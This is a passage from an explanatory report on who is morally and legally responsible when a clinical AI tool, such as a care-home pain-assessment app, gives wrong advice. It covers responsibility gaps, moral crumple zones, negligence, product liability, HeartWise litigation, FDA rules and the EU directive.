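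Königs also answers the worry that makers and users would become careless if gaps let them escape blame. If gaps occur only where people took care, careless people can never benefit from one. This is right in principle, but someone has to show who was careless, and that is difficult when nobody can say why the app failed and five parties can blame one another. Königs sets aside the difficulty of dividing responsibility among many people because it also arises without AI, but it is a large part of the problem on the ward.

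In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne objects that a responsibility gap nobody needs to worry about makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. The disagreement is mostly about words, since Königs says that if "gap" means that someone ought to be responsible and isn't, he would conclude that there are no gaps.

### Different gaps, different remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the debate treats several problems as one. They distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. On the ward, a culpability gap would mean that nobody is to blame for the untreated fracture. A gap in moral accountability would mean that nobody can explain to the family why it went untreated, and a gap in public accountability would mean that nobody can explain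 this to an inspector or the public. A gap in active responsibility would mean that nobody had seen it as their job to prevent such a case.

These gaps need different remedies. The home could close the gap in active responsibility by naming a member of staff to review every fall from now on, but that wouldn't show who was to blame for the last fall. Blaming the nurse would fill the culpability gap, rightly or wrongly, but might still leave the family without an explanation.

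Lang and colleagues divide the problem by task instead, and say who should take on each part.

| Gap | What it would mean on the ward | Who should take it on |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Nobody can predict which residents the app will misread | The maker |
| Explanatory | Nobody can tell the family why the app gave a low score | The home and its staff |
| Retrospective accountability | Nobody makes amends for three days of pain | The home and its staff |
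| Corrective | Nobody can prevent the same error next time | The maker |

Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. The family's main question is why nobody examined the hip, and the home can answer it without knowing how the app works. Lang and colleagues are also too pessimistic about correcting opaque systems. They think nobody can work out what caused such a system to misdiagnose a patient, or instruct it not to misdiagnose similar ones. But retraining helped the facial software that struggled with people with dementia, and a home can stop relying on the app after falls without knowing why it fails. Lang and colleagues themselves want companies to study their systems' errors and use them to improve accuracy.

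### Are some gaps welcome?

Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In a tragic choice, every option sacrifices something important, and whoever chooses has to live with it. A nurse alone at night with two residents in agony has to leave one of them waiting. If software decided whom she treats first, no human would have to carry the burden of choosing.

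Whether a resident has a broken hip is a question of fact, not a tragic choice, and a wrong answer protects nothing else of value. Danaher's argument therefore gives no reason to welcome a responsibility gap in the assessment of pain. It may apply to the treatment decision, such as when a strong opioid would ease a frail man's pain but leave him too drowsy to eat. But if the home had software make that decision, someone would first have to specify how much pain relief is worth compared with alertness. The home would still have made the tragic choice, only earlier and for every resident at once. Delegating the choice could also relieve the staff but harm the family, if it left the family with nobody who would discuss it with them.

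### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that harm from AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. He is concerned with answerability and proposes a strict version of it. People are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. His main example, taken from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people, so the driver owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. As Giubilini explains, Kiener would not demand an answer from someone like Duff's guest, who broke a vase hidden behind a door, because people have no such obligation towards vases.

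Kiener's argument builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after someone fails to do what it requires. Parents who ought to take their children to the beach today, but can't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver was obliged to guard against accidents, and because of that obligation he still has something to do after one happens. He would disrespect the family if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks strict answerability best explains what the driver owes them, but admits that this is not conclusive proof.

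The nurse, the home and the app's maker all contributed to the delay on the ward, and all had an obligation to guard against untreated pain. Each therefore owes the family an answer, even if each was careful. A small contribution may weaken this duty, or mean that the family should ask someone else first, but it does not remove the duty. A supervisor whom the nurse did not consult owes no answer, even if she would also have trusted the app, because she did not contribute to the delay.

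The doctor's position is less clear. Nobody called her, so at most she contributed by not checking on the resident, and Kiener leaves aside responsibility for omissions. This limits how far his account applies to the hip case, where most of the failures were omissions.

Kiener expects critics to say that answerability cannot replace blame. He replies that once people reliably answer to those they harm, it is unclear what blame would add, and that their answers may reveal a fault that deserves blame anyway. For the family, an honest explanation may well matter more than finding a culprit. An explanation will not pay for the resident's care, but who pays is a question of liability rather than blame.

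### Taking responsibility

If many people are answerable, the family cannot realistically demand an answer from all of them, and it would be arbitrary to pick one. Kiener proposes that someone volunteer. In earlier work, he argued that a suitably placed person can make herself responsible for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that she is. Critics objected that a declaration cannot create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now replies that the volunteer was already answerable, and that her declaration permits others to demand an answer from her without treating her unfairly.

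The home's manager would be a good person to volunteer to take responsibility, since she has the records and can change the procedures. The nurse may be the most likely to come forward, because she was there and feels guilty, but if the home lets her take all the blame, the family gets an answer from the person who knows least about why the home bought the app and how it trained its staff.

Lang and colleagues also think people should take responsibility for harm that is not their fault, but they want the tool's makers and users to share that responsibility. In their example, the radiologist would tell the patient that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this caused her grave harm, and that he is sorry to have failed her. The hospital might help with the costs, and the company that made the tool would study the error. They think taking responsibility in this way is praiseworthy,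 and that refusing to do so is wrong but not blameworthy.

Their reason is that everyone involved chose an opaque tool knowing that it would sometimes fail for reasons nobody could see. Avoiding the tool would not have spared them this problem, because unaided doctors have blind spots too. The argument justifies asking something of the maker and the home, which made that choice knowingly, but it is weaker for the nurse. The proposal also assigns two of the four gaps jointly to the institution and its staff without specifying how to divide them, and that division is what the home and the nurse are most likely to fight over.

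A clinician's apology may also be used against them in court. Lang and colleagues reply that if the tool reduces errors overall, clinicians should face fewer claims. That may be true of clinicians as a group, but it doesn't help an individual clinician who is sued after apologizing.

### When the wrong person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. She named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at a person's expense. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. Accounts of the crash focused mainly on the serious mistakes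 they made, but Elish drew attention to how automation had left pilots with little practice for such a moment.

A person in a moral crumple zone may be partly at fault. The pilots flew badly, and the nurse walked away from a restless man. But they are treated unjustly because they take all the blame for failures that others helped cause.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) raise a related legal concern in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They fear that clinicians will absorb legal liability as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares a competing interest as "a potential liability sink". The paper concerns the usual arrangement, in which software recommends a treatment, such as starting a diabetic on insulin, and a clinician accepts or replaces the recommendation.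 Under National Health Service guidance in England, a professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. Companies also have a reason to leave the decision to a clinician, because software that only supports decisions reaches the market faster and more cheaply than software that makes diagnoses.

A patient who wants compensation can sue the software company or the clinician. Suing the company would usually require her to prove a defect in an opaque product, which takes expensive experts. The clinician is the easier target, because the patient needs to show only ordinary negligence and the clinician's employer will normally have to pay. Even when the employer pays, the clinician is not fully protected, because the employer's liability depends on a finding that the clinician was at fault.

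Lawton and colleagues also compare clinicians to people in self-driving cars, who have to take over whenever the system requires it. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact, and in countries where liability depends on fault, the driver would probably still be liable. The nurse has more time, but her screen doesn't show that she needs to take over.

Being the person at fault can do lasting damage. Clinicians involved in a patient's injury can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Learning from the mistake can help them cope, but Lawton and colleagues point out that when nobody can explain an error, clinicians can learn little from it beyond distrusting the machine.

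The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham define agency laundering as using a technology or process to act, and letting it obscure one's responsibility and keep others from demanding an account of the results. A manager would launder her agency if she set the app's cut-off high to reduce calls to the doctor, and later told the family that the algorithm had detected no severe pain. A nurse could do it by scanning a resident who is plainly in pain until the app gives a low score, and recording only that score.

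| | What happens | Who gains | Does anyone need to intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral crumple zone | The person nearest the failure takes the blame for it | Those who built or run the system | No, it is enough that this person is the most visible |
| Liability sink | Legal fault settles on the clinician | Mainly the software company | No, it can result from which claims are easiest to win |
| Agency laundering | Someone hides behind the tool | Whoever is hiding | Usually, since someone has to use the tool as cover |

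Agency laundering can look like a responsibility gap, because in both cases the family is told that no person made the decision. But there is no gap if someone is responsible and hiding it. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to find out who set the cut-off, what they knew about its effects, and why they chose it. The same investigation could show that the nurse is a moral crumple zone even if nobody meant to make her one, for example if the home knew its nurses had no time to examine residents after a low score.

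### Has the professional accepted the risk?

One could object that the nurse is a qualified professional who chose to rely on the app, and so accepted the risk that it would be wrong. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, like Porter and colleagues, rejects the idea that a clinician's accountability can pass to a tool. A rule that professionals answer for whatever they rely on would also give them a reason to check it. The objection applies strongly to a doctor who buys an app for her own practice, reads its error rates and accepts them.

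But even if no accountability can pass to the tool, the clinician does not necessarily keep all of it. The maker and the home can also be responsible for their own choices. The nurse did not choose the app, and may not have been free to refuse it. In Matthias's account, users accept responsibility for a machine because they can learn from the manual what it will do. If the nurse cannot learn from the instructions when a low score is unreliable, she lacks the control that would make it fair to say she accepted the risk.

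She may not be able to check the app either. Lawton and colleagues point out that a clinician may not know that a tool is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Forming her own opinion before she sees the app's helps only partly, because she still has to decide which to trust if the two disagree.

This reply only partly excuses the nurse. Although she could not check the app, she could still examine the resident. By becoming a nurse, she accepted a duty to look after people in pain, whichever app her employer bought. If she had the time and authority to examine a restless man after a fall and did not, she is to blame for that. She is not to blame for missing an error in the software. The home chose the app and knew how many residents each nurse had to see, so it is much more plausible that the home accepted the risk of such errors than that she did.

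A different design could make it fairer to ask more of her. Lawton and colleagues suggest that software could predict how each treatment would affect a patient's blood tests or risk of a heart attack, rather than recommend insulin, and let the doctor and patient discuss the options. A pain app designed this way would show the nurse which signs of pain it had found and which it had not looked for. She could then see that a low score left out something she had noticed.

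## Who is liable when a clinician relies on a tool and a patient is harmed?

An employer or a manufacturer may be liable for harm without being at fault. A family's two main options for seeking compensation for the untreated fracture are a negligence claim against the clinicians and the home, and a product liability claim against the app's maker.

### Negligence and the standard of care

Negligence law requires clinicians to meet the standard of care, which is what a reasonable professional would have done in the circumstances. A clinician who meets it is not negligent, even if the decision turns out to be wrong. The standard is the same for beginners and veterans, so patients can count on basic competence without asking about each nurse's experience.

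Courts rely on other professionals to judge what was reasonable. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) traces the English approach to *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient had electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint, and the convulsions injured him severely. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions, and the hospital won because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what it had done. Since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), that opinion must also have a logical basis, so an indefensible practice is not protected just because the whole profession follows it. American courts also rely on expert witnesses, who usually testify about what competent clinicians customarily do.

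In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the weighing behind such judgements as a formula. It is negligent to skip a precaution if its burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL. Suppose examining a resident costs £10 of a nurse's time, and missing serious pain does £600 of harm. In the earlier example, one low score in ten was wrong for restless residents who had just fallen. Skipping their examination would do £60 of harm on average, so the nurse should examine them. Among all residents, only 1.2% of low scores were wrong, so the expected harm is about £7, less than the £10 burden, and she may skip the examination.

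English courts do not apply the formula, and Berz treats it only as an aid to thinking. She adds that it works only if someone can estimate the inputs, which is difficult when a tool is opaque. The nurse cannot know that one low score in ten is wrong unless the maker or the home has measured it. But she doesn't need the exact figure to see that a restless man on the floor is at more risk than a calm one in bed.

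The family must also prove causation. If an examination that evening would have revealed the fracture, the failure to examine caused three days of pain. If the resident later died of an unrelated infection, the home would not be liable for his death, however careless the nurse had been.

Missing records can help the family. Berz describes a worker's lawsuit in which the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence because the employer had failed to take compulsory noise measurements. She thinks courts could treat AI similarly. If a home had a duty to keep the app's readings and deleted them, it should not benefit from the uncertainty about what the nurse saw.

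### Following and rejecting advice

A clinician can follow or reject a tool's advice, and the advice can turn out right or wrong.

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician followed it | Usually no avoidable harm, so no claim | Liable if a reasonable clinician would not have followed it |
| Clinician rejected it | Liable if a reasonable clinician would have followed it | Usually no avoidable harm, so no claim |

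Lawsuits come from two of the four cases, when a clinician follows wrong advice or rejects right advice. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out how American law would treat these cases. They also distinguished advice that matched standard care from advice that departed from it.

On their analysis, the AI's advice made no difference to liability. Doctors were liable only if they departed from standard care, both when they followed wrong advice and when they rejected correct advice.

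Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that doctors face the least legal risk when they use AI to confirm what they already planned to do. They therefore worried that fear of lawsuits would keep doctors from following useful but unusual AI advice, a concern that Tobia and colleagues later tested.

The nurse in the hip case followed wrong advice from the app, but under the 2019 analysis the app would hardly matter to her liability. If competent nurses examine a restless resident after a fall, she fell below the standard of care, and the app's low score does not excuse her. If they would have watched him until morning, she met the standard that night, though probably not over the next two days.

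### When using AI becomes normal

The 2019 analysis based its standard of care on medicine without AI, which made sense when few doctors used AI. By early 2026, most American doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association used it at work. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) warned that the standard of care may evolve to include AI. If it does, a doctor who ignores a tool's advice, or never consults the tool, may be departing from standard care. Mock jurors already seem to judge radiologists more harshly for overruling an AI that was right.

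However, using AI has become more customary for paperwork than for diagnosis. A lawyer would struggle to find experts to testify that every competent doctor consults an AI before diagnosing an injury such as a hairline fracture.

Some legal scholars think the law will require doctors to use a machine once it is demonstrably better than they are. But Berz says that English doctors have no general duty to follow AI recommendations today, and that better average accuracy should not be enough to create one. A tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor treating a particular patient. It may also improve results overall while doing worse for people with rare conditions or from minorities underrepresented in its training data.

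Berz argues that a clinician can have a duty to follow a tool only if the tool is lawful, suitable for the patient, and endorsed by an authoritative body, such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which publishes guidance for the National Health Service. The clinician must also be able to understand, in medical terms, why the tool made its recommendation. A doctor who then rejects the advice should, in Berz's view, have to explain why. The doctor could point out that the patient differed from those the tool was built for, or that the training data were biased, but unease about computers would not be enough.

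The requirement that clinicians understand each recommendation is the most disputable. It would let a doctor ignore an opaque tool without legal risk, even if trials showed that the tool caught far more cancers than doctors in every group of patients. Explanations can also mislead, as the citations may have done in Chanda and colleagues' study. Berz's worry about minorities is a good reason to demand accuracy figures for patients like the one being treated. Those figures would probably protect patients better than a coloured map of the areas that influenced the software's output.

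Berz's conditions also help clinicians who follow a tool. In her example, a doctor uses an endorsed tool to look for early brain tumours, the tool misses one, and the doctor investigates no further. The endorsement is good evidence that the doctor acted reasonably, unless the doctor used the tool on patients for whom it had not been validated, ignored the limits in the manual or overlooked conflicting signs. If a mistake could be grave and the tool gives no intelligible reason for its output, Berz thinks the doctor may have to check by conventional means. The nurse had a conflicting sign in front of her, so even an endorsement from NICE would have been a weak defence.

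### Suing the maker

Product liability concerns defects in the product rather than the conduct of the person using it. American law recognises three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its own design, a design defect if the design is unreasonably dangerous, and a warning defect if the maker failed to give adequate instructions or warnings. For example, a pain app would have a design defect if its cut-off for severe pain was so high that it missed many fractures that a practical alternative would have caught.

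A wrong reading does not prove that a tool is defective, because even a well-made tool makes some errors. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product, since product liability was developed for physical goods. According to Medical Brief, Cohen says that patients may struggle to get information about how an AI works, to propose a reasonable alternative design, or to prove that the AI caused the harm. He adds that the doctor, hospital and maker may each blame the others.

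The learned intermediary doctrine gives makers of medical products a further defence against claims that they failed to warn patients. Under the doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides what the patient needs to know. This makes sense for drugs because patients can't get them without a prescription and the doctor knows their medical history. A software company can argue that it also has to warn only the clinician who uses its tool.

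The analogy is weaker when the clinician cannot act on the warning. A doctor can follow the warning "Do not combine with drug X," but a nurse who reads "Results may be inaccurate" still does not know which results to distrust. The doctrine also does not excuse a bad design. In the hip case, no doctor saw the score, so the maker would have to argue that the nurse was the learned intermediary, even though courts developed the doctrine mainly for prescribers.

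The New Jersey case *Skounakis v. Sotillo* raised the question of who is liable without resolving it. *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?* (Weiss, 2018), a lawyer's commentary on the appeal, describes the facts. Dr Sotillo prescribed Melissa Skounakis an unusual combination of phendimetrazine and liothyronine for weight loss. She died of a blocked coronary artery. Her husband sued the doctor and Dr. G's Franchising Companies, whose software had allegedly endorsed the combination.

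The husband's expert, a cardiologist, said the combination was dangerous and that the program should not have included it. The trial court excluded his evidence because he knew nothing about software, so both claims failed. In March 2018, the appeal court revived them. The cardiologist did not need to explain the program's code, because the question was whether the drugs it recommended were suitable for this patient.

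This makes it easier to sue over a tool whose advice is plainly bad medicine, because a doctor can testify to that without looking inside the software, as when a cardiologist says that nobody should combine two drugs. It helps less with a tool that is usually right, because one missed fracture doesn't show whether an app misses too many. To show that, the family would need an expert on testing such tools, as well as the maker's data.

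Weiss notes that the appeal left open how accurate such software has to be and whether the learned intermediary doctrine protects its supplier. Liothyronine's official label warned against using the drug for weight loss or combining it with drugs like phendimetrazine. If the program had recommended the combination but told doctors to check the labels, the supplier could say that it had directed them to the warning. But the supplier could have read the same label before programming the recommendation, and a general instruction to check seems a poor excuse for specific advice that the label contradicts.

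### Sampson v. HeartWise

The best-known American case about screening software arose from a clinic visit in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went there because his father had died of a congenital heart defect eight months earlier and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic ran a screening programme under licence from HeartWise, a Texas company. The Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 opinion, reproduced on FindLaw as *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, describes how the work was divided.

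The clinic's staff performed up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal". No HeartWise doctor reviewed the report before the company returned it. Sampson's report labelled the ultrasound measurements of his heart's main pumping chamber as normal. It also listed his electrocardiogram as normal, but that was the clinic's own interpretation. On 18 September, a nurse practitioner went through the report with him and, according to his mother, told him in substance that he had a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later. An autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital condition different from his father's.

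Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors who owned it. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial, and she appealed.

| Claim | Result on appeal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, against HeartWise | Dismissal upheld | Interpretation and diagnosis were the doctors' task |
| Fraud, against HeartWise | Revived | Evidence that its website influenced Sampson |
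| Fraud, against the clinic | Dismissal upheld | No evidence that its posters and brochures changed what he did |
| Negligence, against the clinic and doctors | Revived | They had never asked for judgment on this claim |

On negligence, the widow compared HeartWise to a distributor whose vending machine had electrocuted a child in a hotel. An earlier court had held that the distributor owed the child a duty of care because such an accident was foreseeable. The Alabama court agreed that a mistake in a HeartWise report could foreseeably injure a patient. But under the licence, HeartWise was responsible only for entering the data correctly and using accurate rules to classify them, and the widow had not alleged or shown an error in either. She had complained that HeartWise misread her husband's tests and failed to refer him to a cardiologist, but reading the tests and making referrals were the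 doctors' responsibilities.

The widow's experts did not help her case against HeartWise, the programme's maker. The cardiologist said that the programme suited people in their fifties, that the clinic should never have used it for a 29-year-old, and that he was not criticising HeartWise. The widow also argued that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but her original complaint did not include this claim and neither expert supported it.

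The fraud claim concerned the promises in HeartWise's advertising. Sampson's mother testified that the family had probably read the company's website together before booking. She also said that her son would have gone on his sister's recommendation alone, but the court held that a jury could believe the website had helped persuade him. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false or had caused his death, because the defendants had not raised those points in the trial court.

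Bettelheim (2026) writes in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer in the case wasn't held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. This is accurate for the negligence ruling, but the developer could still have been held liable on the fraud claim. The summary also omits that the court revived the negligence claim against the doctors. The court did so on purely procedural grounds and never considered whether the doctors had been careless. One justice would have let the dismissal of that claim stand because the widow had not objected to the procedural mistake in the trial court.

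The ruling therefore does not give makers general immunity. A widow who could prove that the software's cut-offs were wrong would have a much better claim. HeartWise told the court that its program was like an X-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets. But the software did part of the assessment itself by labelling a measurement "normal", which an X-ray machine does not do. The opinion does not rule out suing a maker over that part.

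A maker's advertising can also undermine its defence that a tool only informs the doctor. A HeartWise brochure said the assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", but the company's lawyers said it did not diagnose anything. A care-home resident's family could make a similar point if a maker advertised its app as an objective measure of pain and later argued that the nurse should have known not to rely on it.

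### Can the clinician review the basis?

American regulation also depends on what the clinician is supposed to do with a tool's output. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) describes a patchwork of rules, most of which cover AI in every sector without mentioning health care. The FDA oversees only software that counts as a medical device, and a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026.

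To qualify, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings. It must use the kind of medical information clinicians normally discuss, such as test results and guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision, so software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify. Finally, it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

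For the last condition, the FDA expects the maker to explain in plain language whom the software is for, what data it needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in tests. The software should also show the clinician which facts about the patient it used and whether any were missing. A program that recommends an antibiotic could pass if it displays the infection, the patient's allergy and the relevant guideline, but would fail if it gave only a recommendation from a secret formula. The FDA also doubts that clinicians have time to review the basis of advice in an emergency. The 2026 version is more relaxed about software that offers a single recommendation. The agency generally won't object to it as long as only one option is medically appropriate and the other conditions hold.

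The pain app analyses images of a face, so it cannot use the exemption. A program that calculated a pain score only from a nurse's written notes might qualify if the nurse could see how each note affected the score.

State law mainly determines who is liable, but the exemption affects the arguments. If a tool passes the test, the maker can sell it without FDA review and then tell a court that the clinician could have checked the advice, which strengthens the case against the clinician. If a tool fails the test, its maker must satisfy the FDA, and the patient's lawyers can look for violations of the conditions of sale. Full premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, can also protect a maker by blocking many claims under state law. Most AI devices reach the market by easier routes, which usually give less protection.

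The test concerns what the software is meant to let clinicians do, which they may not do in practice. A doctor with forty alerts to clear before lunch may never open the explanation. If she follows a bad recommendation, the maker can point to the explanation she could have read, and she can reply that no reasonable doctor would have had time. The hospital that set her workload may then be the most suitable defendant, because a hospital can be negligent in choosing a tool, training its staff or leaving them too little time.

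### Europe's new rules

The European Union has made it easier to sue a tool's maker. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software and AI systems, while the 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. Under the new directive, a nursing-home resident injured by a defective app would not have to prove that its maker was careless. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older products remain under the 1985 directive.

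The resident would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A maker can't escape liability by showing that the defect came from its own later update or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

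The directive helps with proof in two ways. A claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must also presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use.

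A further presumption applies when a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its link to the injury, especially because of technical complexity. She then needs to show only that the defect or link is likely, and the court must presume it. The maker can always rebut the presumption with its own evidence.

These rules would not make the hip case easy. A low score for a man with a broken hip, unlike a frozen screen, is not an obvious malfunction, because even a good app sometimes gives one. The family would have to show that the app probably missed more pain than people are entitled to expect. But the family could ask for the maker's test results, and if the maker defied a court order to hand them over, the court would presume a defect. If the nurse had also been careless, that would not reduce what the maker owed the family, though the maker might recover some of the money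 from the home afterwards.

The directive does not cover claims against the nurse or the home for their own negligence. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal after announcing its plan to do so in February 2025, so these claims still depend on each country's law.

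Even the withdrawn proposal might not have helped patients much when a clinician relied on an AI's advice. According to Berz, it assumed that such cases posed no special difficulty compared with ordinary negligence. She thinks this overlooks how hard it is for clinicians to question advice from an opaque system. As a result, from December 2026, a European patient gets more help in suing the maker of a new tool than in suing the hospital that misused it.

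### What doctors, hospitals and makers want

In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for clinical AI liability. It gives distinct responsibilities to doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The AMA had already sought limits on doctors' liability for AI errors when it commented on the White House's AI Action Plan. It argues that doctors shouldn't have to protect patients from harm by AI when so much about the tools is outside their control. The framework also opposes the clauses by which vendors pass the cost of claims to their customers, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

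In November, the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. Under its proposal, AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular tool would be liable for its harmful errors. Bettelheim cites the AMA's example of a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the doctor may have no way to check.

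The example is a good argument for protecting a doctor who could not have known that results were missing, but negligence law already protects her if a reasonable doctor would not have noticed either. The proposed shield would therefore matter most when a court might wrongly find her negligent, or when she was careless while using the tool as intended. Shielding her in the second case would leave some patients worse off, unless using the tool "as intended" includes reasonable checking.

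The insurance requirement matters to patients for the same reason. If the law removed the doctor as a defendant and the vendor was a start-up with no money, an injured patient could win in court and receive nothing. The AMA represents doctors, so its policy also barely covers the nurse, who has less say over which tools she uses than most doctors do.

Hospitals and device makers have mostly taken positions on who should monitor the tools. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do it, because hospitals can't easily find flaws in opaque systems. AdvaMed, the American device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Neither position directly addresses the AMA's view on liability, but monitoring affects liability because whoever monitors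 a tool will learn about its errors first, and a company that knows of a danger and does nothing is much easier to sue.

### Makers who accept liability

A few companies accept liability for tools that work without a clinician's judgement. Digital Diagnostics sells LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The FDA authorised it in 2018 under its earlier name, IDx-DR. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in a year, without a specialist interpreting the photographs first. The company accepts liability for the accuracy of the result when the clinic uses the product properly, and carries malpractice insurance.

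LumineticsCore and HeartWise's software both produce results that patients may take as reassurance. HeartWise's contract left the interpretation of those results to a doctor. Digital Diagnostics cannot plausibly do the same with LumineticsCore, because the product is meant to make a specialist's interpretation unnecessary. Its promise still doesn't cover a clinic that forgets to refer a patient after the software detects damage, and the clinic remains responsible for that mistake.

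Doctronic, an American company, has an agreement with the state of Utah, announced in January 2026, that lets its AI renew prescriptions for many common medicines. Doctors review the renewals during an initial phase, after which the AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The company took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI. This gives injured patients an identifiable party with money to sue, but it does not guarantee that every injured patient will be paid, since policies have limits and exclusions.

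Such arrangements work best for narrow tasks with measurable error rates, because an insurer can price the risk. Suppose a screening tool misses the disease in 1% of all the people it tests, and one miss in a hundred leads to a payment of $200,000. Liability then costs an average of $20 per test, which the company can add to its price. A pain app is harder to insure, because a company like PainChek's maker would be promising to pay for mistakes in the carer's checklists as well as in its own software.

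### Should whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply pay?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing accident costs on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent an accident whenever prevention costs less than the harm, and nobody wastes money on more expensive precautions. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA made a related argument in an interview with TechNation, saying that the right party to hold liable is often the developer, the vendor or the organisation that bought the technology, and that placing all the liability on the end user "seems misguided".

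The argument is persuasive for errors that only become visible across many cases. In an invented example, 2,000 care homes use an app that often gives low pain scores to residents with broken hips. Each home sees so few of these fractures that it might take years to notice the pattern. The maker could find it much sooner by combining reports from all the homes, and an on-screen warning might cost it £50,000, or £25 per home. If only the nurses were liable, they would have to protect themselves by distrusting every low score, which would cost far more than the warning and make the app nearly useless.

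But the maker can find the pattern only if the homes report what later happened to residents. The warning also achieves nothing if the home gives the nurse no time to examine anyone. And if a man is groaning on the floor, the nurse can prevent the harm more cheaply than any software company by looking at his hip. The cheapest precaution may require all three parties to act, leaving no single party to bear the whole cost.

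Requiring the maker to pay for every error could also backfire. Suppose an app misses 10 residents in pain where nurses using a paper form would miss 20. If the maker has to pay for its 10 misses and nobody pays for the 20, the app may become so expensive that homes go back to paper. Homes might accept the higher price, but only if untreated pain already costs them money. A rule that holds the maker liable only for fault or defects avoids part of this problem, because the maker doesn't have to pay for the errors of a well-designed and well-tested product.

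Hospitals and vendors can also shift the cost between themselves by contract, wherever the law first places it. The nurse and the resident have no part in that contract, so the legal rule matters most to them. Calabresi's argument supports the AMA's view that clinicians should not be liable by default, and also supports holding hospitals liable for tools they impose. It gives much less support for shielding a clinician who ignored an obvious warning sign, because she was the one who could have prevented the harm with almost no effort.

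Some harms are hard for anyone to prevent. If the nurse, the home and the maker had all taken proper care, the family would probably have no claim against anyone, even under the new European directive. Berz suggests that lawmakers could consider no-fault compensation in limited areas where opacity makes it impracticable to attribute harm. New Zealand already compensates many treatment injuries without proof of fault. Such a scheme would pay the family sooner and spare the nurse a lawsuit, but unless the fund charged makers and homes according to their safety records, they would have less financial reason to prevent another missed fracture.

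## When does the law require a human to decide?

Some laws restrict delegation to automated tools. They may require a human to make the decision, supervise the tool, or hear the affected person's objections afterwards. An organisation can break these laws even if the tool was right and nobody was harmed, whereas a negligence claim requires an injury.

### When a score counts as the decision

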